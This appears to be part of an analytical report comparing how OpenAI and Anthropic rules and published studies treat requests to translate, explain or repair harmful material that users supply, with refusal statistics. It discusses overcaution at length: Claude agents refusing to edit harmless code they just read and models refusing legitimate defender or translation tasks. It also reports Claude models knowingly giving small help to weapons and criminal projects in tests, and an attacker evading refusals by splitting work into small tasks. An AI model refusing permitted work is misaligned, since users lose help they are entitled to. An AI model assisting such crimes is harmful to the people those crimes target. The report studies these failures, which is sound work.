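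Other changes concern assistants that take actions. According to Mowshowitz, models should now treat the side effects of their actions as real unless someone explicitly instructs them otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test. A model that can run the encrypting program therefore shouldn't assume that the machine is sealed just because it looks like a test machine. OpenAI also lowered the authority of its general guidance on controlling side effects, so users can now explicitly override it. It also added that models should not get around a prohibition through delegation or indirect action, so a model that isn't allowed to repair the program shouldn't hand the repair to another AI agent.

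### Written rules and trained judgement

Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's Model Spec as a set of principles and rules of action, and contrasts it with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which emphasises character and virtue. He thinks the October 2026 revision may have widened the difference.

The choice matters for checking tasks because the right response depends heavily on details that a general rule can't anticipate. Under a list of permitted tasks, everyone who asks for a summary gets the same answer. A model relying on judgement could consider how severe the harm would be, how close the program is to working and what the conversation suggests about the user. It might then give the administrator more help than a strict rule would allow, but its behaviour would be harder for users to predict.

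OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) defends explicit rules mainly because other people can inspect them. When a rule is published, the public can tell whether a refusal is a mistake or a deliberate choice, and can argue for a different rule. OpenAI argues that if a company told its models only to be helpful and safe, the models would decide what to refuse and people couldn't debate the boundaries. Specific rules also help because a model rarely knows the user's full situation, what will happen to its answer or what safeguards exist elsewhere. OpenAI doesn't think explicit rules can cover everything, and it compares the Model Spec to a constitution together with the rulings that settle difficult cases.

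OpenAI has published few rulings of that kind on checking tasks. Mowshowitz complains that many of the examples added in October 2026 have obvious answers and don't teach a model how to handle difficult cases. The same criticism partly applies to the older bomb examples, where one user announces a plan to build a bomb and the other reveals nothing. Many real users would fall in between, like someone who pastes an attack program with an error message and asks what is wrong.

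Models also don't always follow the written rules. OpenAI usually writes the Model Spec to describe how its models should behave up to three months ahead, and acknowledges that its current models don't fully comply. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well models follow the document. The tests try to cover as much of it as possible with few examples, so readers can't infer much from an overall score about how well models follow the transformation rule.

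### Wider access for people the company has checked

Export and secrecy laws often allow an act only with permission, which an assistant can rarely confirm from a conversation. OpenAI has begun to solve this problem by checking some users in advance and giving them access to more capable or less restricted tools.

OpenAI's main programme for security work is Daybreak. According to the company's *Changelog*, approved defenders have been able to apply for two levels of access, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, since August 2026. The programme is meant to help them go from finding a security problem to confirming that a fix works, in projects the system's owner has explicitly authorised. OpenAI recommends Blue for most defensive work, including searching for vulnerabilities. A November entry adds GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model for investigating vulnerabilities, reproducing them in an authorised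 test environment and verifying fixes.

These tasks closely match what software testers call debugging. Investigating a vulnerability is diagnosis, reproducing it usually means running something, and verifying a fix is confirmation testing. But the defender is fixing the vulnerable product, not the program that attacks it. OpenAI's short descriptions don't mention working out why a piece of malware won't run. The closest task they do mention is reproducing a vulnerability, because a defender may have to get a faulty exploit working on a test machine to show that the danger is real. If Daybreak permits that, it lets vetted users make a repair that the transformation rule would normally forbid.

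OpenAI's related Trusted Access scheme requires individuals to have an eligible paid plan, extra account security, a physical security key and an identity check, while organisations go through a separate process. These checks are much better at establishing who users are than what they intend, but they make it harder to open a new account for every question. They may also take too long for an administrator who discovers ransomware on a server at night. Approval isn't necessarily permanent. OpenAI apologised to some Daybreak users for an error that disrupted their access and invited them to reapply, but didn't promise to approve them.

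The equivalent for biology is GPT-6 Rosalind Research, which OpenAI began offering to a limited group of customers on 30 October 2026. According to Releasebot, it is for multi-step life-science research and has safeguards designed for biological work. OpenAI must approve both the organisation and the individual users, and approval for its other biology product, Rosalind Discovery, isn't enough. The announcement doesn't specify which checking tasks the model will do, so a scientist can't tell whether approval would let her ask why an experiment with a dangerous virus had failed. The laboratory trials leave the most uncertainty about this kind of help.

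OpenAI also offers content moderators a much narrower tool, a free classifier that scores images for possible child sexual abuse material, including AI-generated images. Approved organisations have been able to use it since November 2026. Trained reviewers can use the scores to decide what to look at first, and the organisations remain responsible for any decision or report. Under the February 2025 categories, this was the only kind of material that models could not transform even when the user supplied it. The classifier helps moderators check whether an image is harmful, but it does not allow the material to be translated, edited or used for any other task.

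## Do models refuse less when the harmful material comes from the user?

OpenAI's transformation rule covers how its models should treat harmful text that a user supplies. Researchers have tested models from several companies and found evidence that older ones refused much less often when the request already contained the harmful material. There is less evidence about the newest models. In some tests they refuse nearly all openly malicious coding requests, but the published scores don't separate requests to write harmful code from requests to rework existing harmful code.

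### Writing malicious code and reworking it

Chen, Ning and colleagues (2024) compared the two kinds of request directly in *RMCBench*. They built 473 prompts from malicious code in 392 popular repositories on GitHub, a website where programmers share their work. Some prompts asked the model to write a malicious program from a description. The others supplied malicious code and asked the model to translate it into another programming language or complete a missing part.

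On average, the 11 models refused 40.36 per cent of the requests to write code from a description, but only 11.52 per cent of the requests to translate or complete existing code. The first figure includes 100 prompts written to get around the models' safeguards. Without them, it rises to about 42.7 per cent.

Some of this gap comes from how the researchers worded the prompts. The models refused 60.8 per cent of the time when a description used openly malicious terms such as "virus", but 28.4 per cent of the time when it only described what the code should do. The requests to translate or complete code are more like the second group, because the harmful part was in the code and the instruction was ordinary. On that fairer comparison, the gap is about 17 percentage points, and the models still refused more than twice as often when they had to write the code from scratch.

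Chen and colleagues also found that models refused requests to complete supplied code about twice as often as requests to translate it (15.36 per cent against 7.29 per cent). Completion is riskier and closer to repair, because it gives the user a part that was missing, while translation converts code the user already has. Even so, the models refused fewer than one in six completion requests.

Neither task is debugging, because the models weren't asked why a program had failed. The models' help might also have made little difference to a real user, who could have downloaded the complete program from the public repositories the code came from. A refusal rate doesn't measure that difference, or whether the code worked when a model didn't refuse.

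### Malicious coding requests in 2026

The models in that comparison included GPT-4 and Llama 2, which are now several generations old. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February, reports much higher refusal rates. In one test, the model was given coding tools and refused all but one of 150 malicious requests. Anthropic considers this test saturated, meaning that recent models all score too close to the maximum for it to show much further improvement.

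A second test used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic ran 49 malicious prompts ten times each, on subjects such as creating malware and writing software to monitor people without their consent. Without extra instructions, Opus 4.6 refused 83.2 per cent of the time, Opus 4.5 refused 77.8 per cent and the smaller Sonnet 4.5 refused 63.1 per cent. Sonnet 4.5 had refused 98.7 per cent of the requests in the first test, so a model's refusal rate can depend a great deal on which malicious requests the testers choose.

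Newer models have continued to improve, though not in every respect. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in Claude Code much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones. According to Anthropic, the more powerful Mythos 5 scored between two earlier Claude models on coding and computer-use safety tests.

These results don't show whether Claude still refuses less when the user supplies the harmful code. A request for help with creating malware could be a request to write it or to fix a broken sample, and Anthropic reports one refusal rate for the whole set. A model could refuse almost every request to write malware, repair most of the samples users paste in, and still score well if the test contained few repairs. This is a realistic concern because the Iranian malware developer in Anthropic's September report got less consistent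 refusals after splitting the work into small, ordinary-looking tasks.

The model's own refusals are also no longer the only barrier. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes them as the same model with different levels of safeguards. Fable is for general use and has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for the versions released in November, and says that organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply to use Mythos. Fable's safeguards might therefore block an extortionist or an administrator even if the model itself would have fixed their program.

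### Nine ordinary tasks with harmful texts

The most detailed study of user-supplied material, *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, tested nine models on harmful texts rather than programs. The 1,357 texts contained hate, harassment, violence, sexual material or encouragement of self-harm. The researchers asked each model to do nine ordinary tasks with each text, such as translating or summarising it, which produced 12,213 responses per model. OpenAI's automatic moderation tool then classified each response as harmful or not. The tool agreed with human reviewers about 80 per cent of the time.

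The study uses two measures:

- The *harmful-response rate* is the share of the 1,357 texts for which a model gave a harmful response to a particular task. It runs from 0 to 1.
- The *harmful-response count* is the number of the nine tasks on which a particular text drew a harmful response from the model. It runs from 0 to 9.

The average rates across the nine models varied widely from task to task:

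| Task | Average harmful-response rate |
|---|---|
| Translate the text into Chinese | 0.512 |
| Summarise it | 0.400 |
| Explain it with examples | 0.352 |
| Write a story based on it | 0.325 |
| Polish it | 0.319 |
| Extend it | 0.268 |
| Suggest how to spread its ideas | 0.145 |
| Write posts about an invented ethnic group in its style | 0.095 |
| Write posts about that group on its topic | 0.071 |

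The models produced harmful material most often when they mainly had to rework the user's text, and least often when they had to write something mostly new. This looks like the pattern in *RMCBench*, but the two studies measured different things, and a low harmful-response rate doesn't mean a model refused. A model could write pleasant posts about the invented ethnic group and so follow the instruction reasonably well without harming anyone, but a faithful translation of a hateful text will almost always be hateful. Some of the difference between 0.512 and 0.071 therefore comes from the tasks themselves and not from reluctance to write new harmful material.

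One model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, also broke the pattern. It had a rate of 0.414 when it imitated a text's style in posts about the invented group, compared with 0.021 for Alibaba's Qwen3. The researchers scored how closely each harmful response followed the supplied text on a scale from 1 to 5. Gemini's imitations averaged only 1.8, so it was apparently supplying much of the harmful material itself.

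A smaller experiment in the same study better isolates the effect of the material's source. Six older models had to write posts about a fictional character, using 94 of the hateful texts. In one version the models could use only the supplied text, and in the other they could also use their own knowledge. GPT-4 Turbo's harmful-response rate was 0.319 higher when it could use only the supplied text. The increase was 0.234 for Vicuna, 0.128 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.085 for Gemma, while Llama 2 and Llama 3 gave no harmful responses in either version.

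The researchers conclude that models check supplied material less strictly than what they produce from their own knowledge. That would explain the results, but a simpler possible explanation is that a model restricted to a hateful text has very little harmless material to work with, so it will produce more hateful posts even if it checks both sources equally strictly.

### An error in the averages

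The two measures in the study are different summaries of the same responses, so they should agree. If a model gives harmful responses to a third of the texts on every task, each text should draw three harmful responses on average. In general, the average count per text should be nine times the average rate per task. For several models it isn't:

| Model | Average rate | Nine times the rate | Reported average count |
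|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.448 | 4.032 | 4.035 |
| Qwen3 | 0.438 | 3.942 | 3.942 |
| Vicuna | 0.432 | 3.888 | 3.868 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.389 | 3.501 | 3.498 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.355 | 3.195 | 3.195 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.217 | 1.953 | 1.905 |
| Gemma | 0.118 | 1.062 | 1.061 |
| Llama 2 | 0.087 | 0.783 | 0.680 |
| Llama 3 | 0.043 | 0.387 | 0.178 |

Rounding can explain differences of up to about 0.005. It could account for those in five of the models, including GPT-5.2, but not in Vicuna, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 2 or Llama 3. The mismatch is worst for Llama 3, whose reported count is less than half what its rate implies.

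The models' reported counts are probably right and their reported rates wrong. The study also reports Llama 3's average count for each of the ten categories of harmful text, and weighting those averages by the number of texts in each category gives 0.178 again. The rates in the table of tasks also support the counts. They average 0.276, which matches the models' reported counts divided by nine, whereas the models' reported rates average 0.281. Llama 3's true rate is therefore probably about 0.020 instead of 0.043.

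The error does not change the ranking. Llama 3 still produced the fewest harmful responses, and GPT-5.2 still produced many more than GPT-4 Turbo.

### Is a faithful translation a failure?

The study treats the difference between the two OpenAI models, GPT-4 Turbo from April 2024 and GPT-5.2 from December 2025, as a sign that newer models are not necessarily safer. But OpenAI's transformation rule was in place by February 2025, so a translation that the study counts as a harmful response may be what OpenAI wanted from GPT-5.2.

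The researchers would reply that the model should have stopped, as they think a human translator would. Their prompts can't show which standard is better, because each contained only a task and a text, and a model couldn't tell whether the user was a moderator or someone who wanted to send a threat.

When categories are weighted by their number of texts, the two categories of violent material account for about half of the difference between GPT-5.2 and GPT-4 Turbo, although they contain only 15 per cent of the texts. OpenAI's moderation tool classifies any content that depicts death or injury as violence, so it could flag a translated war story. GPT-5.2 gave fewer harmful responses than GPT-4 Turbo on sexual texts.

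But OpenAI's rule forbids a model to add harmful content, and when the task was to extend a text, GPT-5.2's harmful-response rate was 0.354, nearly three times GPT-4 Turbo's 0.120. Its average count for texts that give instructions for self-harm was 2.938 out of nine, compared with 0.822 for GPT-4 Turbo. These results suggest that GPT-5.2 was less cautious with some supplied material, even by OpenAI's own standard.

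Another possible objection is that the texts were artificial. The researchers used a language model trained to comply with every request. It wrote questions, such as how to defame an ethnic group, and then answered them. The researchers kept the answers that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged. Two people read a sample of 400 and agreed that all were harmful. The researchers also compared 184 real posts from the online forum 4chan with rewritten versions. GPT-5.2 averaged 3.266 harmful responses to the real posts and 3.199 to the rewritten ones, and the other models' results were similarly close.

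This is good evidence that artificial wording didn't distort the results much. The requests still aren't realistic, since real users write longer or shorter messages and often explain what they want. The researchers advise caution about the absolute rates.

The study's main limitation as evidence about debugging is its choice of tasks and material. The closest of its nine tasks to debugging was polishing a text, and none of the texts was a program or laboratory protocol that could fail to work. A model might respond quite differently if asked to fix one of those.

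The models are also out of date. Six of the nine were released in 2024 or earlier. The other three, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3, were recent when the study came out in March 2026 but now have successors. The study didn't include any Claude models.

### Asking the model to check first

Models may process harmful material because they don't check whether it is harmful. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* tested this by asking the same six older models to translate the 94 hateful texts, with and without an instruction to first check whether the text broke the rules. People, not the moderation tool, judged the responses.

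The instruction cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmful-response rate from 1, meaning it had translated every text, to 0.277. The rates for the other five models fell below 0.05. The models nearly always refused to translate texts they judged harmful and translated those they judged harmless. The researchers therefore describe them as "unwitting accomplices" that can recognise harmful material but don't always do so.

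Another explanation is that the instruction revealed what the researchers wanted. An employee asked to check whether a document breaks the rules before translating it will probably guess that refusing is acceptable. A model may have learned to respond the same way, and if so, it might also start refusing material that it should translate. The experiment couldn't detect such refusals because all 94 texts were hateful.

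Anthropic's tests of Claude Code fill part of this gap, since they included 61 legitimate or dual-use prompts as well as the 49 malicious ones. Anthropic repeated the tests after adding instructions to the general guidance that Claude Code gives the model, and a reminder, each time the model read a file, to consider whether the file was malicious.

| Model | Malicious requests refused | Refused after the changes | Success on legitimate and dual-use requests | Success after the changes |
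|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.2% | 99.6% | 91.8% | 95.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 77.8% | 97.4% | 93.1% | 96.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.1% | 95.1% | 96.6% | 98.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 69.4% | 96.7% | 84.9% | 86.1% |

All four models refused more of the malicious requests and helped with more of the others, so a reminder to check doesn't have to make a model refuse more legitimate requests. The reminder seems especially well suited to debugging because it appears just as the agent opens the user's file, when the instruction to fix it may sound ordinary.

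However, Anthropic tested the two changes together, so the improvement may come more from the added instructions than from the reminder. Its examples of legitimate and dual-use requests include checking websites for weaknesses and analysing the results of an authorised attack test. Helping an administrator with a real piece of ransomware is harder, because a model that correctly concludes her file is malicious still has to decide whether to explain it to her. A high score on Anthropic's legitimate prompts doesn't guarantee that it would.

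### Help with harmful projects in office programs

Models may also be less careful when they work inside other software. In early 2026, Anthropic tried out a new kind of test in which one AI model played a malicious user and Claude operated a simulated computer. The computer had a word processor and a spreadsheet program, and the model playing the user could put files on it for Claude to find.

In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were more susceptible to misuse in these tests. In some cases the models knowingly gave small amounts of help to efforts to develop chemical weapons and to other serious crimes. In one example, Anthropic says, Opus 4.6 worked on the accounts of a group that the scenario strongly implied was a criminal gang.

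Keeping accounts is an ordinary task, like translation, and the harm lies in the project the accounts serve. Anthropic doesn't say whether the gang's spreadsheet existed before Claude began working on it, so the user may or may not have supplied it. Either way, Claude had strong hints about what it was helping with, so the failure can't simply be that it never noticed.

"Small" may also understate the chemical-weapons case, since the system card describes the information that Opus 4.6 put into a spreadsheet as detailed. Some kinds of misuse in these tests were absent or much rarer when Claude only exchanged text with a user, and Anthropic concluded that its usual safety training probably works less well when a model operates a computer through its screen. Opus 4.5 gave similar results, so the weakness predates Opus 4.6.

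The report in which Anthropic summarised the finding also gave a risk rating of low but not negligible. According to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns*, that rating was mostly about harmful things a model might do without malicious instructions from people. It therefore offers little reassurance about users who ask for help with a crime.

Anthropic also has a larger, separate test of malicious computer use, with 112 tasks that each model attempted twice. Opus 4.6 refused about 88 per cent of the time, almost exactly as often as Opus 4.5. Those tasks involved surveillance, harmful content and large-scale abuse, so the result is weak evidence about weapons or gang accounts. Anthropic published examples from the pilot tests but no refusal rate, and the malicious user in those tests was an AI model looking for weaknesses. The examples show that Claude could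 give this kind of help in early 2026, but not how often a real user would have got it.

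## How often do models refuse legitimate checking?

Published rates of refusal for legitimate checking range from zero to more than 40 per cent, depending on the task, the model and what the researchers counted as a refusal. The true rate is hard to establish because someone first has to decide which requests the model should have answered, such as one from an administrator who needs help examining ransomware she found on her server.

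### Requests from a defence competition

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests from defenders in the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which American student teams protect live computer systems from professional attackers. Each request was a single message to one of three models from 2024, and the researchers treated all the requests as legitimate.

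The models refused 12.2 per cent of the requests overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5 per cent, GPT-4o 10.2 per cent and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6 per cent. The models refused 43.8 per cent of requests about system hardening (changing a computer's settings to make it harder to attack), 34.3 per cent of those about malware analysis, 22.7 per cent of those about assessing vulnerabilities and none of those about reading system logs.

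Malware analysis is the category closest to a checking task, but its reported refusal rate is probably too high. Campbell and colleagues detected refusals by searching the replies for set phrases, including "could be used for" and "potentially malicious", which a helpful explanation of malware might well contain. When three of the researchers read 200 replies, they judged 35 per cent to be refusals, while the automatic search had flagged 50 per cent. The two methods agreed on 80 per cent of the replies, which implies that about 35 of the 100 flagged replies weren't refusals.

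Campbell and colleagues accept that their rates are upper bounds. Scaling every rate down by a third wouldn't give the true rates, because flagged replies made up a far larger share of the 200 replies than of the full set. Requests were also sorted into tasks automatically, and any request that contained a word like "virus" or "ransomware" counted as malware analysis, whatever the student wanted done.

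### Do certain words cause refusals?

In the paper's best-known result, models refused requests containing security-sensitive words 2.72 times as often as equivalent neutral requests (30.5 per cent against 11.2 per cent). The list of 11 sensitive words included "exploit", "payload" and "shell".

"Equivalent" is misleading because it suggests pairs of requests that ask for the same thing in different words, but the researchers seem to have divided the whole set into requests with and without words like "exploit". A student who uses such a word is often asking for something different from a student who doesn't, and some of the gap must come from that.

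The 11 words also explain fewer refusals than the ratio suggests. The published percentages imply that only about 120 of the 2,390 requests contained any of them, and that those requests account for about 36 of the 291 refusals, or roughly one in eight.

In a further analysis, Campbell and colleagues found that a request's overall meaning predicted refusal better than specific words did. They trained simple programs to predict which requests the models would refuse, and scored the predictions on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A program given only whether a request contained the listed words or a claim of authorisation scored 0.572, while one given a numerical summary of the request's meaning scored 0.827. The researchers conclude that models refuse requests close in meaning to harmful ones and fail to reason about intent.

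The first half of that conclusion is plausible, but the second doesn't follow, because a careful person who refused only the riskiest requests would also produce refusals that cluster by meaning. The data can't settle the matter because they include no attackers. If a model that refuses 12 per cent of defenders also refuses 90 per cent of attackers, it distinguishes between them fairly well, but if it refuses only 12 per cent of attackers, it doesn't distinguish between them at all.

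### Saying that you have permission

The models refused 21.8 per cent of requests from students who said they were authorised, for example by mentioning that they were on the defending team, compared with 11.6 per cent of requests from other students. The refusal rate was 50 per cent when a request contained both a claim of authorisation and one of the sensitive words, but that figure is very uncertain because the published percentages imply that only about ten requests contained both.

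The gap may exist because students mentioned the competition mainly when they knew a request looked bad. To test this, the researchers had the requests rewritten without the claims and sent them again. The refusal rate fell to 13.7 per cent, closing about four-fifths of the gap. This is the best evidence in the paper that the claims themselves led to refusals. It would be stronger if the researchers had also resent the original wording, since a model can refuse a request once and answer it the next time.

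Some of the refusals may have been reasonable. In the paper's one worked example, a student preparing for a competition try-out asked for a program to try default passwords on every web application on a network. Such a program is an attack tool, and the model has only the student's word that the purpose is legitimate.

Campbell and colleagues suggest two reasons why a claim of permission might backfire. The claim may confirm to the model that the request is sensitive, or the model may have learned that attackers often make such claims falsely. The second reason would justify some suspicion only if attackers make the claim more often than defenders do. If both groups make it equally often, the claim carries no information and shouldn't change the answer. A model usually can't check the claim, which is why OpenAI vets some defenders in advance. But a model that can't check the claim should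 ignore it, and this hardly justifies refusing nearly twice as often.

### Refusing to translate or label a sentence

Models also refuse ordinary language tasks because of the text involved. For example, a user might ask a model to translate a hostile sentence or classify its tone as positive or negative. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) treated the task as a possible cause of mistaken refusals, along with the model, the wording of the prompt and the identity the model was told to adopt.

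Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, studied the effect of the task in detail in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. They took five tasks from *SafeConstellations*, a 2025 paper by Maskey, Yadav and colleagues, and later extended the set to 12. The texts ranged from harmless to openly harmful. These are the results for the nine tasks that the researchers class as benign:

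| Task | Prompts counted as legitimate | Mistaken refusals | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate the text | 49 | 18 | 36.7% |
| Label its sentiment | 47 | 13 | 27.7% |
| Pick out keywords | 645 | 155 | 24.0% |
| Draft a message based on it | 186 | 12 | 6.5% |
| Label each word's part of speech | 186 | 3 | 1.6% |
| Shuffle its letters | 186 | 3 | 1.6% |
| Shuffle its words | 186 | 1 | 0.5% |
| Decrypt it | 60 | 0 | 0% |
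| Answer a question from it | 30 | 0 | 0% |

Translation had the highest refusal rate. Yet in the nine-model study of harmful texts in ordinary tasks, translation was the task on which models most often produced harmful responses, and Llama 3 produced the fewest of any model. Llama 3's low score looks less impressive if a closely related model refuses more than a third of legitimate translations. But the two studies define a good answer differently. The earlier study counts a faithful translation of a hateful sentence as a failure, while Maskey and colleagues would count a refusal to translate it as the failure.

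Maskey and colleagues don't apply their definition of over-refusal consistently. They define it as refusing a benign task, however harmful the text is, but they also count refusals of harmful prompts as correct even when the task is benign. For example, they count ten refusals to translate as correct, although their definition would make these over-refusals. They also tested fewer than 50 prompts each for translation and sentiment, so the rates for those tasks could easily be ten percentage points too high or too low.

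Refusing to label sentiment is the hardest of these refusals to defend, because the answer is a single word, such as "negative", that the user couldn't misuse. The researchers ran into a similar problem when they used GPT-4o to classify Llama's replies and Claude Sonnet 5 to check the classifications. Some of Claude's judgements failed on safety grounds, even though it only had to say whether Llama had refused.

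### Why these refusals are hard to remove

As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, which researchers can treat as a point in space. Maskey and colleagues compared the points for prompts that Llama answered, harmful prompts it refused and legitimate prompts it refused by mistake. For each task, they measured the direction from the average point for answered prompts to the average point for refused ones.

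For harmful prompts, the refusal direction was similar across tasks, and a single direction captured 79.7 per cent of the set of task directions. For mistaken refusals, a single direction captured only 46.9 per cent, so refusing to translate and refusing to label sentiment seemed to work partly differently inside the model.

The points also grouped mainly by task. The separation between tasks peaked at 0.45 on a scale from −1 to 1, where higher means more clearly separated groups. The separation between answered and refused prompts within a task reached only 0.17. A translation request that Llama refused by mistake was therefore closer to the translation requests it completed than to the harmful requests it correctly refused.

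If this account is right, developers can't remove mistaken refusals by making a model less likely to refuse in general. The two kinds of refusal overlap enough that a general change affects both, and in the experiments it removed more of the correct refusals than the mistaken ones. Fixing the problem for translation might do little for sentiment labelling. The decision to refuse seems to be spread over many parts of the model's later layers, and the researchers found no single component responsible for it.

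The evidence is much weaker outside Llama. In Qwen2.5 7B, a single direction captured 78.9 per cent of the set for harmful refusals and 74.6 per cent for mistaken ones. The gap was also small in Gemma 3 4B, at about six points. Maskey and colleagues acknowledge that the difference is decisive only in Llama and that larger models may behave differently. Their first set of Llama prompts also contained only 48 mistaken refusals, all in translation and sentiment labelling. The extended set contained 233, but two-thirds came from picking out keywords.

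### Claude Code's malware instruction

Developers can also cause refusals with a few words of instruction. Claude Code gives the model standing instructions in each session. Users normally don't see these instructions, but some have extracted and published successive versions.

transitive-bullshit's *Unminified prompts and tool definitions for Claude Code* includes the early 2025 prompt from version 0.2.9. In it, Anthropic told Claude not to write or explain code "that may be used maliciously", even for users who said it was for education. Claude had to guess a project's purpose from its file and folder names before starting work. If the project seemed malicious, Claude had to refuse even to answer questions about it. Anthropic also told Claude not to say why it couldn't help, because explanations sounded preachy. An administrator who opened the encrypting program in this version should therefore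 have got a short refusal with no reason.

By September 2025, Anthropic had changed the rule. *I was 40+ years old when Claude hacked itself* (Zechner, 2025) compares the old and new wording. Under the new rule, Claude should help only with defensive security and refuse to "create, modify, or improve code that may be used maliciously", but it no longer has to refuse to explain such code. This matches the difference between diagnosis and repair quite well, and it would let the administrator find out what the program does.

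Anthropic didn't make the same change everywhere. *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7*, Anthropic's published instructions for the chat version of a model released in April 2026, says that Claude does not "write, explain, or work on malicious code", even for an apparently good reason.

| Instructions | Explaining malicious code | Improving it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, early 2025 | Refuse | Refuse |
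| Claude Code, by September 2025 | No longer forbidden | Refuse |
| Claude chat, Opus 4.7 | Refuse | Refuse |

Read literally, these rules would let the same administrator have her ransomware explained in the programming tool but not in the chat window. This difference is hard to justify on grounds of risk, especially since the programming tool can also edit and run the code.

### A reminder with two meanings

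The software attached a reminder to every file Claude read, and this instruction caused the most trouble. Under it, Claude had to consider whether the file was malware and could analyse the code, but had to refuse to improve the code.

A person would probably take this to mean that Claude should refuse to improve the code if it is malware. But the last part leaves out that condition, and "the code" could just as well mean whatever Claude has just read. If Claude reads it that way, it might explain every file it opens and edit none, which would make it nearly useless as a programming agent.

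In 2026, users reported this behaviour. *Regression*, a discussion on the technology forum Hacker News, concerns a GitHub issue about refusals by subagents, the helpers that a main agent starts for parts of a job. The person who posted it was using Claude Managed Agents, a related Anthropic service, to write code at work. The agent would check a file, confirm that it wasn't malware, and then stop because it concluded that it still wasn't allowed to change the code. The user's company paid for each of these sessions. *Opus 4.7 Refuses to Edit Code It Just Read*, a post on rentierdigital's personal blog and so a weak source, describes the same pattern in GitHub issues from April. The subagents politely reported that they had an instruction not to augment the code.

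A milder version of the problem was constant checking. In *Claude Code Opus 4.7 keeps checking on malware*, a user posting as decide1000 reported that Claude noted at the start of each task that the user's own file was not malware. Another user in the discussion said Opus 4.7 had found a bug in an open-source program and then refused to help write a fix. It would discuss the bug but not write any code, which is the right way to handle malware but not an ordinary program.

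These reports are surprising because a similar reminder didn't reduce legitimate help in Anthropic's February tests. Opus 4.7 came later and may have taken the wording more literally than the models in those tests did. Two users in the decide1000 discussion, neither claiming to speak for Anthropic, blamed a clash between the new model and the instructions in older versions of Claude Code. The dates fit their explanation. decide1000 was running version 2.1.98, and according to Anthropic's release notes, support for Opus 4.7's new settings arrived in version 2.1.111 on 16 April.

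An outdated program is a less convincing explanation for the Managed Agents case, since users of that service can't easily replace the software that supplies the instructions. The word "regression" in the GitHub issue's title also implies that Anthropic had fixed the fault before and it had come back. The person who posted the discussion believed that Anthropic had acted the first time only because of complaints on Hacker News.

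Anthropic's public explanations from that spring concern other faults. Its engineering post about Claude Code's declining quality described a lower default effort level, a bug that made Claude forgetful and an instruction to write less. Its release notes for 13 to 18 April don't mention the malware reminder either.

Anthropic may have removed the reminder since then. Piebald's *Claude Code System Prompts*, which the software company extracts from each release, lists dozens of reminders in the version of 22 June 2026, none of them about malware. The AI Corner's *Anthropic Deleted 80% of Claude Code's Prompt. It Got Smarter* reports that Claude Code's creator, Boris Cherny, removes instructions as models improve, but it doesn't say what happened to this one. Neither source establishes the current wording, and by 3 December Claude Code had reached version 2.1.335, nearly 150 version numbers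 after the one on Piebald's June list, according to Releasebot's *Claude Code Updates & Release Notes*.

### What the refusals cost and what they prevent

Anthropic had a good reason for the rule. A check when the agent opens a file can catch the extortionist with the broken program, whose request alone might look ordinary. In the February tests, the reminder and the added instructions together raised Opus 4.6's refusal rate for malicious requests by about 16 percentage points.

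Almost every file an agent reads is harmless, so even a low rate of mistaken refusals can disrupt many legitimate sessions. If one session in 10,000 involves real malware, a million sessions would include 100 malicious ones, and an improvement as large as the one in Anthropic's tests would stop about 16 more of them. If an ambiguous reminder also made the agent wrongly give up in one harmless session in 1,000, it would disrupt about 1,000 harmless sessions, or some 60 for each additional malicious one stopped. That might be worthwhile if the alternative were 16 working pieces of ransomware and each mistake delayed a programmer by ten minutes, but not if most of the 16 attackers could get the same fix elsewhere.

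The rate at which models refuse legitimate checking isn't fixed, however. Most of these refusals in this case seem to have come from a missing condition, which Anthropic could have supplied in a few words.

A mistaken refusal does more harm to a defender than to an ordinary programmer. Campbell and colleagues note that someone responding to an attack has no time to rephrase a request, and that an autonomous agent may not be able to. An agent that is refused help with one step might leave a system exposed while reporting that the job is done. They also argue that refusals burden only defenders, since attackers can use models without safeguards.

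That last argument goes too far. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic caught users debugging malware on mainstream models, and refusals forced some of those users to split up their work or go elsewhere. But attackers can take their time trying different models, while an administrator may be limited to the one assistant her employer has approved.

Better wording also can't help when the refusal comes from a separate filter. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported in April that Claude Code had suddenly begun blocking security researchers' work on exploits and vulnerabilities, with a message about prohibited cyber content. One researcher, Tim Becker, got the same error each time he tried to resume sessions that had worked days earlier. Exploit development is riskier than explaining malware, so a stricter rule for it is easier to defend. But a sudden block mid-project still disrupts the work, and a researcher who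 can't tell what triggered it has little chance of correcting the mistake.

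## How can consistency be measured?

An assistant handles checking tasks consistently if it treats similar requests alike and varies its treatment according to how much harm its help would add. A model that fixes an extortionist's program on Monday and refuses the same request on Tuesday does not treat similar requests alike. A model that refuses everybody does, but it ignores differences in added harm.

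A model can treat writing and checking consistently without refusing both equally often. Older models refused to write malicious code far more often than they refused to rework it. That gap is reasonable if the rework was mostly translating code that anyone could download, but alarming if it included repairs that got ransomware running. Refusal rates don't distinguish these cases, so a test of consistency also needs to measure how much each answer adds to what the user could already do.

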